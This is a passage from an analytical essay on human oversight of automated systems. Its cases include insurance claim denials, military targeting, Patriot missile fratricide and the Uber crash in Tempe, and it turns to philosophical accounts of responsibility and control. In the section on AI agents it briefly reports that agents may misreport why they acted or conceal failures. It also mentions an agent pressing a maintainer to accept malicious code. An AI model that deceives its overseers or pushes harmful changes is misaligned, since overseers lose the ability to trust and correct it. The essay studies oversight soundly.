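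The lawsuit has not settled the factual dispute. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) gives the 1.2-second figure only as the plaintiffs' allegation. The court found that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had not gone through PxDx, after Cigna supplied a sworn statement and the plaintiffs offered no evidence against it. The court let part of the case continue, but a ruling at this stage does not decide who is right, as Courthouse News explained. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, and a second class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut.

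### Twenty seconds for a target

A similar dispute surrounds Lavender, a system that the Israeli military has reportedly used in Gaza, though the consequences of an error are far graver. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described software that used surveillance data to rate how likely people were to belong to armed groups and listed suspected members as potential targets.

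According to the officers, a person approved each target but often spent only about twenty seconds on it, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The armed groups had no women in their ranks, so this check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man marked because he shared a fighter's name. As in Poland, someone had already set the score at which a person became a suspect, and an officer looking at one name could not judge that choice.

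The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers could attack. It said its analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the requirements of international law.

Both sides therefore agree that analysts use software that gathers intelligence about individuals and that the procedure includes a person. The twenty-second reviews, the check of each target's sex and the military's reliance on the lists remain allegations by anonymous officers, although several gave similar accounts. The denial mostly concerns what the procedure requires, while the officers described what people did in practice, so both accounts could be partly true. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected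 would help settle the matter.

Much of the more recent discussion of AI-assisted targeting concerns speed. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, The Straits Times' reprint of a Financial Times column, argues that systems which leave the final decision to people can still vastly increase the number of potential targets. It also casts doubt on how much control a person can exercise when the time from finding a target to attacking it shrinks from hours to minutes or seconds. The general argument is reasonable, but the column does not document how anyone approved a particular strike.

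### Watching a machine that usually works

Operators on the loop have a different problem. They may have only one thing to watch, but most of the time nothing requires them to act.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described why people struggle to supervise automated systems. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then ask a person to monitor the automation. People are bad at watching for rare events, and an operator who seldom does the task by hand loses the skill to take over. The automation is also most likely to fail in unusual conditions, when taking over requires the most skill. Bainbridge therefore argued that a highly automated system may need a better-trained operator than a manual one.

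Suppose a system needs a person to intervene once every 200 hours. Over 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, its supervisor gets ten chances to practise. She catches nine of the ten problems and misses one. An improved version needs intervention only once every 2,000 hours, but by then she is so out of practice that she has only an even chance of catching the problem. On average, she now misses one problem every two years. The improved system is safer overall, but the supervisor contributes much less to its safety, so her presence is a poor reason to trust it.

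Some people fail to intervene even when the danger is clearly visible. The Financial Times column mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

### The Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery also received no reply to its electronic request for identification. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. (Patriot can fire with an operator's approval or automatically unless an operator intervenes, so the incident does not belong purely to the study of vetoes.)

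The inquiry found that the criteria for recognising this kind of missile were too broad for the conditions in Iraq, and that the crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would probably have changed enough for the software to classify it differently. They could refuse to fire, but their screen showed the Tornado as a missile heading towards them, and waiting would have seemed more dangerous.

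On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It described the system as largely automatic and designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

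That imbalance matters even if the software rarely makes mistakes. Suppose it recognises every missile and mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. If there are 2,000 friendly flights for every missile, it will raise an average of three alarms per missile, two of them for friendly aircraft. A crew that trusts the software's alarms because it is right about 99.9% of aircraft will be wrong about most of them. To avoid this, the crew would need to know how common missiles are as well as how accurate the software is, and have an independent way to check an alarm.

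### The test car in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the employee had been looking at her phone for much of the trip.

The car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the collision. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and did not correctly predict her path. Its designers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked whether the danger was real, and had relied on the operator to step in. But the software was not designed to alert the operator when it detected an emergency,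 and Uber had disabled the car maker's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The operator could see the road for herself, so she had a real power to intervene that the Patriot crew lacked. The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. It suspended road tests after the crash and went back to two people when it resumed them.

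### Agents that ask for permission

Overseeing AI agents involves both kinds of difficulty. The user approves individual steps, as the medical directors and counsellors approved individual cases, but must also monitor a long process that usually goes well. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony here, arguing that the oversight developers now design wears down the abilities it depends on.

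An agent fixing a program might read some files, propose a plan, ask permission to run a command, change several more files and ask again. The agent has already chosen the plan and the step when it asks, and its developers' settings determine which steps need permission. The user may see a command and a short description of its purpose. To judge the command properly, she would need to remember what the agent has done, know what the command will change and anticipate what the agent will do next.

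Mitchell and colleagues report that users who repeatedly approve such requests stop paying close attention, a problem they call approval fatigue. The agent's record, which users could check instead, is long, technical and spread over many components, and it grows faster than they can read it. Agents may also give a false account of why they acted or conceal a failure. Experienced software developers therefore take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

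These shortcuts are often sensible. Suppose an agent makes 80 requests a day and one in 400 would do harm. Reading each request for 30 seconds takes a user 40 minutes a day, and she finds on average one harmful request in a five-day week. If she approves everything without reading it, she saves more than three hours a week and usually sees no bad result. The harmful request might still do damage that far outweighs the time saved, for example by deleting a customer database, but her daily experience gives her little reason to expect that.

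Splitting the work into steps can also hide harm. A user may approve reading a file, then approve connecting to a website, without ever being asked whether the agent may send that file to that website. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, each of her answers may well change what happens next. But none of them settles whether the file may be sent, which is the issue she would care about most.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that careless approvals could teach later agents that poor steps are acceptable, because developers often train models on people's responses. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper based on other research and did not measure how often users approve bad requests. Much of the evidence they cite on approval fatigue and declining skill comes from users' own reports or from other kinds of automation, so it is plausible but uncertain that it applies to agents.

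*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), based on existing research and interviews with 14 experts, similarly concludes that as agents prove useful, operators examine their work less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. If so, an organisation could move from approval to loose supervision without changing its written rules.

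Requests for approval can also go to a second person. The Financial Times column mentions reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. This adds a more experienced reviewer who did not watch the agent work, but it also gives that person a queue of changes to review. Refusal sometimes works. A UK AI Security Institute report of August 2026 describes a human maintainer who refused malicious code that an AI agent had pressed him to accept.

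### Common features and selective publicity

In most of these cases, people made the most important choices long before the operator was involved. They set the cut-off between two profiles, added a nerve test to a list or defined what counts as a missile. Each choice affected thousands of later decisions, but the operator could respond to only one decision at a time. A Cigna doctor who approved a single claim for the nerve test would not have changed the list.

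Going along with the system was also usually the easiest course. Polish counsellors had short interviews and had to justify changes. Cigna's doctors could sign 50 denials together but would have had to open a file to find grounds for an exception. The Patriot crew believed that hesitating would put their own lives at risk. These pressures came from working conditions, so they would affect even operators who did not tend to overtrust machines, and more training in automation bias would not remove them.

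The cases are weaker evidence of how much better people would have done with more time or information. Nobody compared Cigna doctors who read the files with doctors who signed in batches, or independently counted how many Polish clients received the wrong profile. Some of the short reviews may have led to the right decision, since a doctor can quickly reject a claim for a cosmetic treatment that the plan plainly excludes.

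Failures are also more likely than successes to become public. Journalists learned about PxDx from former employees and leaked documents, and about Lavender from officers who objected to what they had seen. Investigators examined the Patriot batteries and the Uber car because people had died. An operator who stops a mistaken payment or brakes in time seldom attracts a reporter or an inquiry. Suppose 1,000 organisations require human approval and it works well in 900 of them. If one failure in ten and one success in 300 reach the news, the public will hear of ten failures and three successes. Failures would make up about 77% of known cases but 10% of all cases.

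Complete records can correct that bias, but more news reports would not. Poland's 0.58% comes from ministry statistics covering every job centre, including those where nothing went wrong, so it is a sound measure of how often counsellors formally overrode the system. It cannot show whether Poland was typical, because researchers and campaigners chose to study the Polish system after it had become controversial.

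## Whether agency moves while responsibility stays

The Polish counsellors, Cigna's doctors and the invented benefits officer all put their names to decisions that other people had largely shaped in advance. A common worry about such arrangements is that effective agency, the power to bring about an outcome for one's own reasons, moves to the system while responsibility stays with the operator. Set out in full, this is an argument with four premises:

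1. A person controls an outcome only so far as it depends on that person's reasons.
2. When a system sets the framing, the outcome depends on the operator's reasons only within that framing.
3. The operator often cannot see the framing or change it.
4. Institutions assign responsibility to whoever approves.

Responsibility and control therefore come apart.

In the case of the man with arrears, the officer's reasons determine which of the three listed actions the office takes, but not whether anyone phones him. If the suspension turns out to be a mistake, she is on record as having approved it.

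Premise 4 is about the responsibility institutions assign, which may differ from the responsibility a person deserves. If the officer deserved blame whether or not she had control, the office would not wrong her by assigning it. The argument therefore supports a complaint only if responsibility requires control, which some philosophers doubt.

### Frankfurt's case against alternatives

People often excuse themselves by saying they had no choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), such excuses seem to rest on the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she could have done otherwise. In *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) attacked this principle with a series of imagined cases.

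In one of Frankfurt's cases, Jones acts for reasons of his own although somebody has also threatened him. He would have given in to the threat, but it is not why he acts, so it does not excuse him. One objection, noted in a handout for MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, is that Jones could still have defied the threat and accepted severe consequences. Frankfurt therefore added a stronger case, which *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Significance of the First Impression* (2009) retells. Black wants Jones to do something but prefers to keep his own involvement hidden. He waits until Jones is about to decide and will step in only if Jones is going to decide otherwise. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as if Black had never existed.

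This is a problem for premise 1. Black had guaranteed the outcome, so it did not depend on Jones's reasons, but Jones still seems responsible for it.

One reply is that Jones still had a small alternative. Black needs some early sign that Jones is about to decide otherwise, and Jones could have given that sign. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, a textbook chapter on the debate, calls this the flicker of freedom. An operator nearly always has such a flicker, since she can hesitate or complain to a colleague. But it is a weak basis for holding her responsible for a suspension that her hesitation would not have prevented.

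A better reply distinguishes two kinds of control. In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), Fischer agreed with Frankfurt that responsibility need not require control. He and Ravizza later called the power to choose among alternatives *regulative control* and argued that responsibility requires only *guidance control*. A person has guidance control when the process that leads to her action is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. A process is moderately responsive if, through it, she would recognise good reasons in a regular, intelligible pattern and act on at least some of them. Although Black blocked the alternatives, Jones has guidance control because he made up his own mind without Black's involvement.

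### Where the benefits officer differs from Jones

Suppose that, with a full list of actions, the officer would have telephoned the claimant in 12 of her 60 files and made the same choice she did in the other 48. In those 48 files, the omission of the telephone option is like Black, because it ruled out something she would not have done anyway. She is as responsible for those decisions as she would have been with a full list.

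In the other 12 files, she approved partly because the option was missing. Frankfurt's argument does not cover these files, since he describes conditions that make another choice impossible but do not bring about the actual one. The record shows 60 approvals, and a reader cannot tell from it which 12 would have been different.

A system that ranks actions and writes reasons also differs from Black because it influences every file. A ticked box beside "suspend the payment" leaves all alternatives open, but it may weaken guidance control by changing how the officer reaches her decision. If the Cigna doctors signed without opening files, nothing in a patient's file could have changed what they did. They were free to approve any claim but lacked guidance control over individual denials. Fischer and Ravizza would still hold a doctor responsible if he was at fault for deciding this way, for example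 because he had time to read the files and chose not to.

Premise 1 therefore holds if "depends on that person's reasons" refers to the process that actually produced the outcome rather than to the alternatives on offer. This reading weakens the argument when a missing option would have made no difference, and strengthens it when the system has shaped the operator's thinking.

An operator's responsibility also depends on what she knows. Fischer and Ravizza describe a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken, through no fault of his own. He becomes "passive" about where the boat goes, and its direction no longer reflects anything about him. An officer who knows that her supervisor reverses every refusal is in a similar position. An officer who wrongly believes that her refusals count is closer to Jones, since she still weighs each file and decides. This is awkward, because a deployer could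 then keep its operators morally responsible by hiding from them how little their refusals achieve. Even if an operator deserves blame for a decision, she may not have had enough control to protect anybody.

### A minister and her papers

The obvious objection to premise 2 is that somebody frames every decision. A minister may sign 30 decisions a day on papers that her private office has chosen, summarised and put in order. People worry about officials' power, but still hold the minister responsible and mostly think this fair. In an article on autonomous weapons, Wood (2026) similarly observes that operating procedures and targeting rules have always spread control over weapons among many people.

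Now suppose software picks the minister's 30 papers from 400 submissions. If this weakens her control, the reason might be scale, opacity or answerability.

A minister has the same control over her own papers whether she alone uses the software or fifty ministers do, but wider use makes it less likely that somebody else will notice a mistake. If five ministers have separate offices, and each office has a one-in-ten chance of leaving out a certain warning, the chance that all five ministers miss it is one in 100,000, assuming the offices err independently. If all five rely on one program with a one-in-ten chance of leaving it out, the chance that they all miss it is one in ten.

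Opacity distinguishes a program from a private secretary less clearly than it seems to. A secretary may be unable to say why a paper struck him as unimportant, while a program could list all 370 rejected papers with their scores. But the scores may not explain much. Matthias points out in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people can test a neural network by watching its outputs but cannot look up what information it contains or, more importantly here, what it lacks.

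The biggest difference between the private secretary and the software is that he answers to the minister. She can ask him what he left out, overrule him and replace him. He knows this, so he has a reason to include a paper she would be furious to have missed, even if no rule mentions it. With software, she is about as well placed as she was with staff if an official in her department can explain its choices and change them when she asks, but she is worse off if it is a vendor's product that nobody in the department can alter.

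The comparison with a minister does not help an employer who wants to blame the benefits officer. A minister can reorganise her office, so holding her responsible for papers she never saw gives her a reason to organise it well. The officer cannot change the list of actions or the rule that picks the files, and blaming her for them gives the people who can change them no reason to improve them.

### Accepting the arrangement

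Premise 3 seems weaker when the operator knew what she was taking on. Matthias explains the ordinary rule with the operating manual, which describes what a machine will do and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. By using the machine as the manual describes, she accepts responsibility for the results. The same rule applies to a candle, although its manual is unwritten. If someone burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

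By this standard, the officer accepts only what she could have understood. If she learned in training that the system checks for overpayments but not underpayments, she cannot later say she assumed it checked for both. If nobody told her that the list omits telephone calls, the omission is more like the exploding candle. A general warning that "the system may be incomplete" does not settle whether she accepted the omission, because she cannot tell from it where to look.

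She also needs some way to act on what she knows. If an officer discovers the omission in March and says nothing until June, even though her supervisor would fix it, she shares responsibility for the files in between. If she reported it in March and was told to carry on, she accepted the arrangement only in the sense that she kept her job.

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, describes police officers who search air passengers on the basis of booking records and social media data. Software estimates how likely each passenger is to belong to a group of criminals. In theory, the officers can ignore the estimate, but Wagner considers this very unlikely, partly because police forces use the searches to test the software, so even a search that finds nothing is useful to them. Some officers who run the system can add a variable, such as whether a passenger paid in cash, and see whether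 they catch more smugglers. They can therefore adjust the framing for later passengers, but the officer who has to search the current passenger cannot.

Wagner's account shows that "the operator" may be several people, and that those who understand and accept the system's framing may not be the people who are held responsible for individual decisions. He relied partly on conversations with people familiar with these systems, so his account does not establish how often officers ignore a lead.

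### Why the operator gets the blame

Premise 4 is a claim about how institutions behave, and *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives the best-known evidence for it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, an operator with limited control absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging but had not shut down the reactor to fix it. Within two weeks, the *Los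 Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

Elish also shows how formal rules can direct blame towards the operator. In 2009, an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot counted as having worked correctly, because certification required only that it give the pilots a specified amount of time to take over. No certificate covered the interaction between the pilots and the automation, so under the rules only the pilots could have failed.

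Elish distinguishes a crumple zone from a scapegoat, which people usually choose. A crumple zone can form unintentionally, through how a system divides its work and how journalists report accidents. The person blamed need not be the operator. Elish suggests that drivers who ran into the back of Google's test cars may have misjudged how cautiously the cars would drive, but the collisions were publicly attributed to human error.

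People sometimes blame the machine instead of the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and press reports blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the software. After the Uber crash in Tempe, by contrast, the local police chief said within days that the company was probably not at fault and that prosecutors might charge the driver. The federal investigation later criticised the company too.

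Premise 4 is therefore true as a tendency, especially soon after a publicised accident. Elish's cases cannot show how strong the tendency is, because she chose them to illustrate the idea. It is also hard to say how much blame is too much. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, did shut off the pumps, and Elish accepts that this made the accident worse.

### Liability without control

Wagner examines routine decisions, where having a human present can benefit the organisation even when there is no accident. Many rules on automated decisions apply only when no person is involved, so an organisation can avoid them by adding someone to rubber-stamp the output. Wagner calls this *quasi-automation*. He also criticises *binary liability*, the assumption that either a human or a machine must be at fault, because it excludes failures that both caused.

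He applies this to drivers of partly automated cars. According to studies he cites, a driver needs about ten seconds to regain basic control after the automation hands over, and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 280 metres in ten seconds and roughly a kilometre in 35. A law that requires a driver to be present gives the public someone to hold liable, but the driver may be little help in an emergency. He also reports that Facebook's content moderation software selects which complaints reach a reviewer, partly by counting how many users have complained. The reviewer then has a few seconds for each item.

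Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation: the operator has little time, few qualifications, high liability or little support, has to adapt to the system, lacks relevant information, or has no real authority to change decisions and rarely does so. These signs fit the Cigna dispute and the Polish job centres well. High liability is less convincing on its own, because a surgeon also bears it and has a great deal of control. None of the seven directly covers who chose the cases or wrote the list of options. Wagner et al. (2025) come closer by asking what decision options an operator gets, along with what data, time and liability.

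Some critics think the phrase "in the loop" encourages evasion. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that keeping a colleague "in the loop" means giving her information, while an engineer's control loop carries instructions back to a machine. An organisation can use the phrase in the first sense and let the public understand it in the second. They quote Green, a critic of human-oversight policies, who warns that such policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) agrees that adding a person should not be a way to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

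### The responsibility gap

Elish and Wagner describe responsibility that falls on the wrong person, while Matthias worried that there might be nobody who could justly be held responsible. He holds that an agent is responsible only if they know the relevant facts, can freely form a decision and can select from "a suitable set of available alternative actions". Even if the benefits officer meets the first two conditions, the list on her screen may not give her a suitable set of alternatives.

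Matthias argues that machines that learn during use put their makers and operators in a similar position. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings after installation. A lift that learns by trial and error will also make some errors however well its makers design it. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over the lift to be responsible for what it did, and calls the result a *responsibility gap*.

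He considers whether a human expert could close the gap by checking a machine's output, such as a lung cancer diagnosis made by software. He replies that the software was built for places with no experts, and that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have an expert beside it. The benefits office faces a milder version of this problem. It bought the system because its officer could not read 5,000 claims, so it cannot also expect her to check how the system sorted them.

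People can be responsible for using a machine even if they could not predict exactly what it would do. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be at fault for selling lifts that learn without warning of the dangers. Similarly, a deployer that knows its system wrongly flags one claimant in 20 can predict that some claimants will suffer, though not which ones. The responsibility gap is therefore widest for types of error that nobody could have anticipated. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the gap into several problems, including the difficulty of blaming anyone and the difficulty of getting a public explanation. A deployer might be able to give an explanation even when nobody deserves blame.

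The three accounts differ in who has control and what happens to responsibility.

| | Responsibility gap | Moral crumple zone | Liable, but not in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described by | Matthias | Elish | Wagner |
| Control over the outcome | Nobody has enough | Many people share it, and the operator's share is limited | The operator has little, and the system largely determines the result |
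| Responsibility | Falls justly on nobody | Falls on the operator in the public's eyes | Falls on the operator formally, and may spare the organisation stricter rules |
| Typical setting | A machine that learns after release | A publicised accident | Routine approvals |

All three could apply to the same benefits file. The system might have learned to treat sudden jumps in income as suspicious without anyone foreseeing it. The office might avoid the rules on automated decisions by pointing to the officer's approval. A newspaper might then report that the officer cut off a man who owed nothing. Elish describes crumple zones as a way operators absorb responsibility when a gap opens.

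### Extending a will or offloading it

When an operator loses control, the system does not necessarily gain it. Wagner calls an automated system the actual decision-maker when a person only rubber-stamps its output. Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, denies that machines decide anything. In his view, machines execute processes, and the people who use them to carry out their own intentions bring about the results.

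Wood's main example is an autonomous weapon that finds tanks by radar, sound and ground vibrations but may mistake a bulldozer for a tank. A soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map. He can keep the weapon away from farms and building sites, launch it at night, require several sensors to agree and load a list of markings it must not attack. Nobody can stop it after launch. Wood still considers it under meaningful human control, because the soldier understood its limits and planned around them. He calls such a machine a *will-extending* system.

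A *will-offloading* system leads people to defer to it instead of pursuing aims of their own. Wood's main example is AI decision support, which recommends targets to people who then approve the strikes. The recommendation comes first and influences all their later thinking. If they come to trust the system more than themselves, Wood argues, they lack meaningful control, even though they make every final choice.

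A weapon with nobody in the loop can be under better control than one with a person approving each strike, which reverses the usual ranking. The same could happen in the benefits office. Suppose an official writes a rule that sends a letter asking for payslips to every claimant whose income suddenly jumps, tests it on old files and lets it run. She may have better control over what happens to those claimants than the officer who approves one of three listed actions in each file.

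Wood considers the objection that somebody also sets the parameters of a decision-support system. A commander might choose the threshold for nominating targets and tell analysts to act on the results, which seems to make both the system and the analysts extensions of the commander's will. Wood answers that the user of an autonomous weapon must think through the whole engagement in advance, whereas a decision-support system produces a recommendation before the person has thought about it. That describes the analysts better than the commander, who may or may not have planned carefully. The distinction therefore applies better to a person's relation to a system than to types of system, because the same software can extend a commander's will and replace an analyst's.

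Wood's standard for control is also low in one respect. He holds that someone who fires blindly into the air still controls the weapon, but uses that control with gross negligence. This standard makes it easier to hold careless deployers responsible, but meeting it does not make anyone safer. Wood also assumes that users act competently and in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, the machines that worried Matthias most.

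Even so, his account changes the conclusion. When the operator neither chose the framing nor could find out what it left out, responsibility for its effects lies mainly with those who set it and those who decided to keep using it. Even if the bias came from a vendor's training and nobody intended it, the deployer still chose to rely on the product. The operator remains responsible for what she does within the frame. If the payslips in front of her explain the arrears and she suspends the payment anyway, she cannot blame the missing telephone call. Holding the deployer responsible need not reduce her responsibility, because blame is not a fixed quantity.

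In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right of people affected by decisions to have a human decide has delivered none of the benefits its supporters expected, from accuracy to dignity. He also concludes that the law should look beyond humans in the loop for ways to foster human agency.

### Whether operators feel responsible

An operator may be responsible without feeling responsible, and the feeling has practical effects. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* uses a distinction from the philosopher Hans Jonas. Legal responsibility means having to repair a loss, and moral responsibility means being open to punishment. A *sense* of responsibility means thinking ahead about how one's actions might affect others. An officer with this sense would open the payslips even if nobody could trace a mistake to her.

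The article claims there is growing evidence that AI weakens the sense of agency. In its first study, on self-driving cars, people who trusted the automation more were less likely to stay aware enough of the situation to take over. Respondents generally said they accepted responsibility when using such a car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control when something went wrong.

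This finding falls short of showing that people feel less responsible when they follow a system, because the respondents accepted responsibility. The study links trust to inattention but does not show that automation caused either. It also measured what people intended to do, which may differ from what they would do on the road. The study is most useful for suggesting that accepting responsibility in general may not make people more watchful. If that also holds in offices, a form on which the benefits officer accepts full responsibility would do little to make her check the files.

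Operators can also feel too responsible. Elish warns that people who believe an accident was their fault might not use their legal rights against a manufacturer. By contrast, Wagner, citing press reports, writes that frequent users of automated driving mostly blame other people for their accidents rather than their own cars.

In a better test, two groups of officers would review the same files, but only one group would see recommendations, some of them wrong. Researchers could then compare how responsible the officers felt for each mistake and check whether those who felt less responsible had opened fewer payslips.

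## Conditions proposed for meaningful human control

A benefits officer who approves 60 files follows the same procedure whether or not her list of options included the right action. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have therefore proposed conditions for control that go beyond approval. They were thinking mostly of weapons, cars and biased software, so it is unclear whether the conditions would also reveal that a system had framed her options.

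### Tracking and tracing

The most influential account comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Like Baum and Laux, they hold that being in the loop is not enough, and they count a lack of options among the reasons. They take Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control and extend it from one person's mind to a whole system of people, software and screens. This gives them two necessary conditions:

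- *Tracking* means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and that someone can verify this.
- *Tracing* means that at least one person who designs or uses the system is able to understand what it can do, and also that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

The word "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate it with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolves in its training photographs had snow behind them, and the program was actually detecting snow. It classified new photographs correctly, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. To track the animal, its answer would have to change when the animal changed and stay the same when only the background changed. A system under meaningful human control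 has to represent the relevant facts in this way and also act on people's reasons for caring about those facts.

The tracing condition requires one person to understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Then nobody satisfies the condition, even though everyone means well.

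### The same file with and without the telephone call

Suppose first that the officer's screen lists all twelve lawful actions. The payslips show three months of arrears, so she telephones the claimant, confirms the explanation and closes the file. If the payslips had shown an undeclared second job, she would have suspended the payment. The outcome changes with the facts and with her reasons, so the tracking condition is met in this case. The tracing condition is also met, provided she knows what the system checks for and accepts that the claimant may blame her for a mistake.

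If the telephone call is removed from the list, she demands documents within ten days, the mildest of the three remaining actions. A tester who replaces the arrears with a second job will see the outcome change from a demand to a suspension, and may conclude that tracking still holds. The tester could also compare the man with another claimant, whose income has jumped for no visible reason and who should send in documents. The reasons in the two files differ, but both people get the same letter. This comparison exposes the missing action, as a husky in the snow would expose the program, but a tester who knows only the listed actions may not think to make it.

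Whether the tracing condition holds depends on why the call is missing from the list. If a manager removed it to save staff time, knew that people with arrears would get letters instead, and accepts the blame, the condition holds even though the officer had no say, because one person has the required understanding. If the software copied its list from old records in which nobody had logged telephone calls, and no one noticed, the condition fails. It also fails if the vendor's engineer knows about the gap but expects the office to fill it, while the manager takes responsibility but believes the list is complete.

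A system can therefore satisfy both conditions even when the operator has little control, because someone else may have that control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and they also accept that meaningful human control does not always prevent wrongdoing. Their example is a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage.

Two of their other examples bear more directly on framing. In a well-known philosophical case, a captain tells a man called Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, or all of them will be shot. Jim makes the choice, but responsibility traces back to the captain, whom they call the "choice architect". In the other example, a pilot flies an aircraft that swerves automatically to avoid collisions. He should check before flying whether the system will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he could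 have checked and did not, he may be responsible for an accident that he can no longer prevent. Designers must not make this check impossible or unduly difficult.

The officer could make a similar check before she opened her first file, by comparing the actions on the screen with those in the rulebook. With one comparison, she would find that the telephone call was missing for all 60 files, but she would not learn how the system had chosen those files.

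### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify whose reasons a system must track, and the relevant people might be operators, designers, legislators or policymakers. For a self-driving car, they suggest that traffic rules set by public authorities should count for more than one driver's peculiar reading of them.

In the benefits office, whether the system meets the tracking condition can depend on whose reasons count. A list that omits the telephone call fails to track the officer's wish to treat claimants fairly, but it tracks the manager's wish to save staff time very well. Whose reasons should count is a moral and political question that someone has to settle before anyone can apply the condition.

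Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, examines three proposals for settling which reasons a system should track. One, from Veluwenkamp (2022) in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, is that systems should track only good reasons and ignore whatever else motivates people. Kozlovski replies that this could make a system overbearing. If a gambling addict tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, his reasons are bad, but it is not clear that the car should refuse.

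Another proposal is to define in advance the moral limits within which a system may operate. The third proposal ranks reasons by how close they are to the immediate action. A driver's wish to steer left is closer than the general aim of safety. In Kozlovski's example, the more distant reason takes precedence, so the car takes over to prevent a collision.

Kozlovski's main objection to all three is that reasons often do not single out one best option. He borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but they aren't exactly equal either, so a coin toss wouldn't be a sensible way to decide. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that people shape who they are by committing to an option in such cases.

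This is a serious problem for using tracking to detect framing. In some files a letter and a telephone call may both be reasonable. The letter gives the claimant time and a written record, while the call is quicker and clears up misunderstandings. If the system lists only the letter, good reasons support what it lists, so a tester will find nothing wrong. But the system has made a choice that the reasons didn't settle, and perhaps somebody in the office should have made it.

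### Four requirements for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the operator instead of the whole system. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing. An operator is effective if and only if she has:

- *causal power*, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
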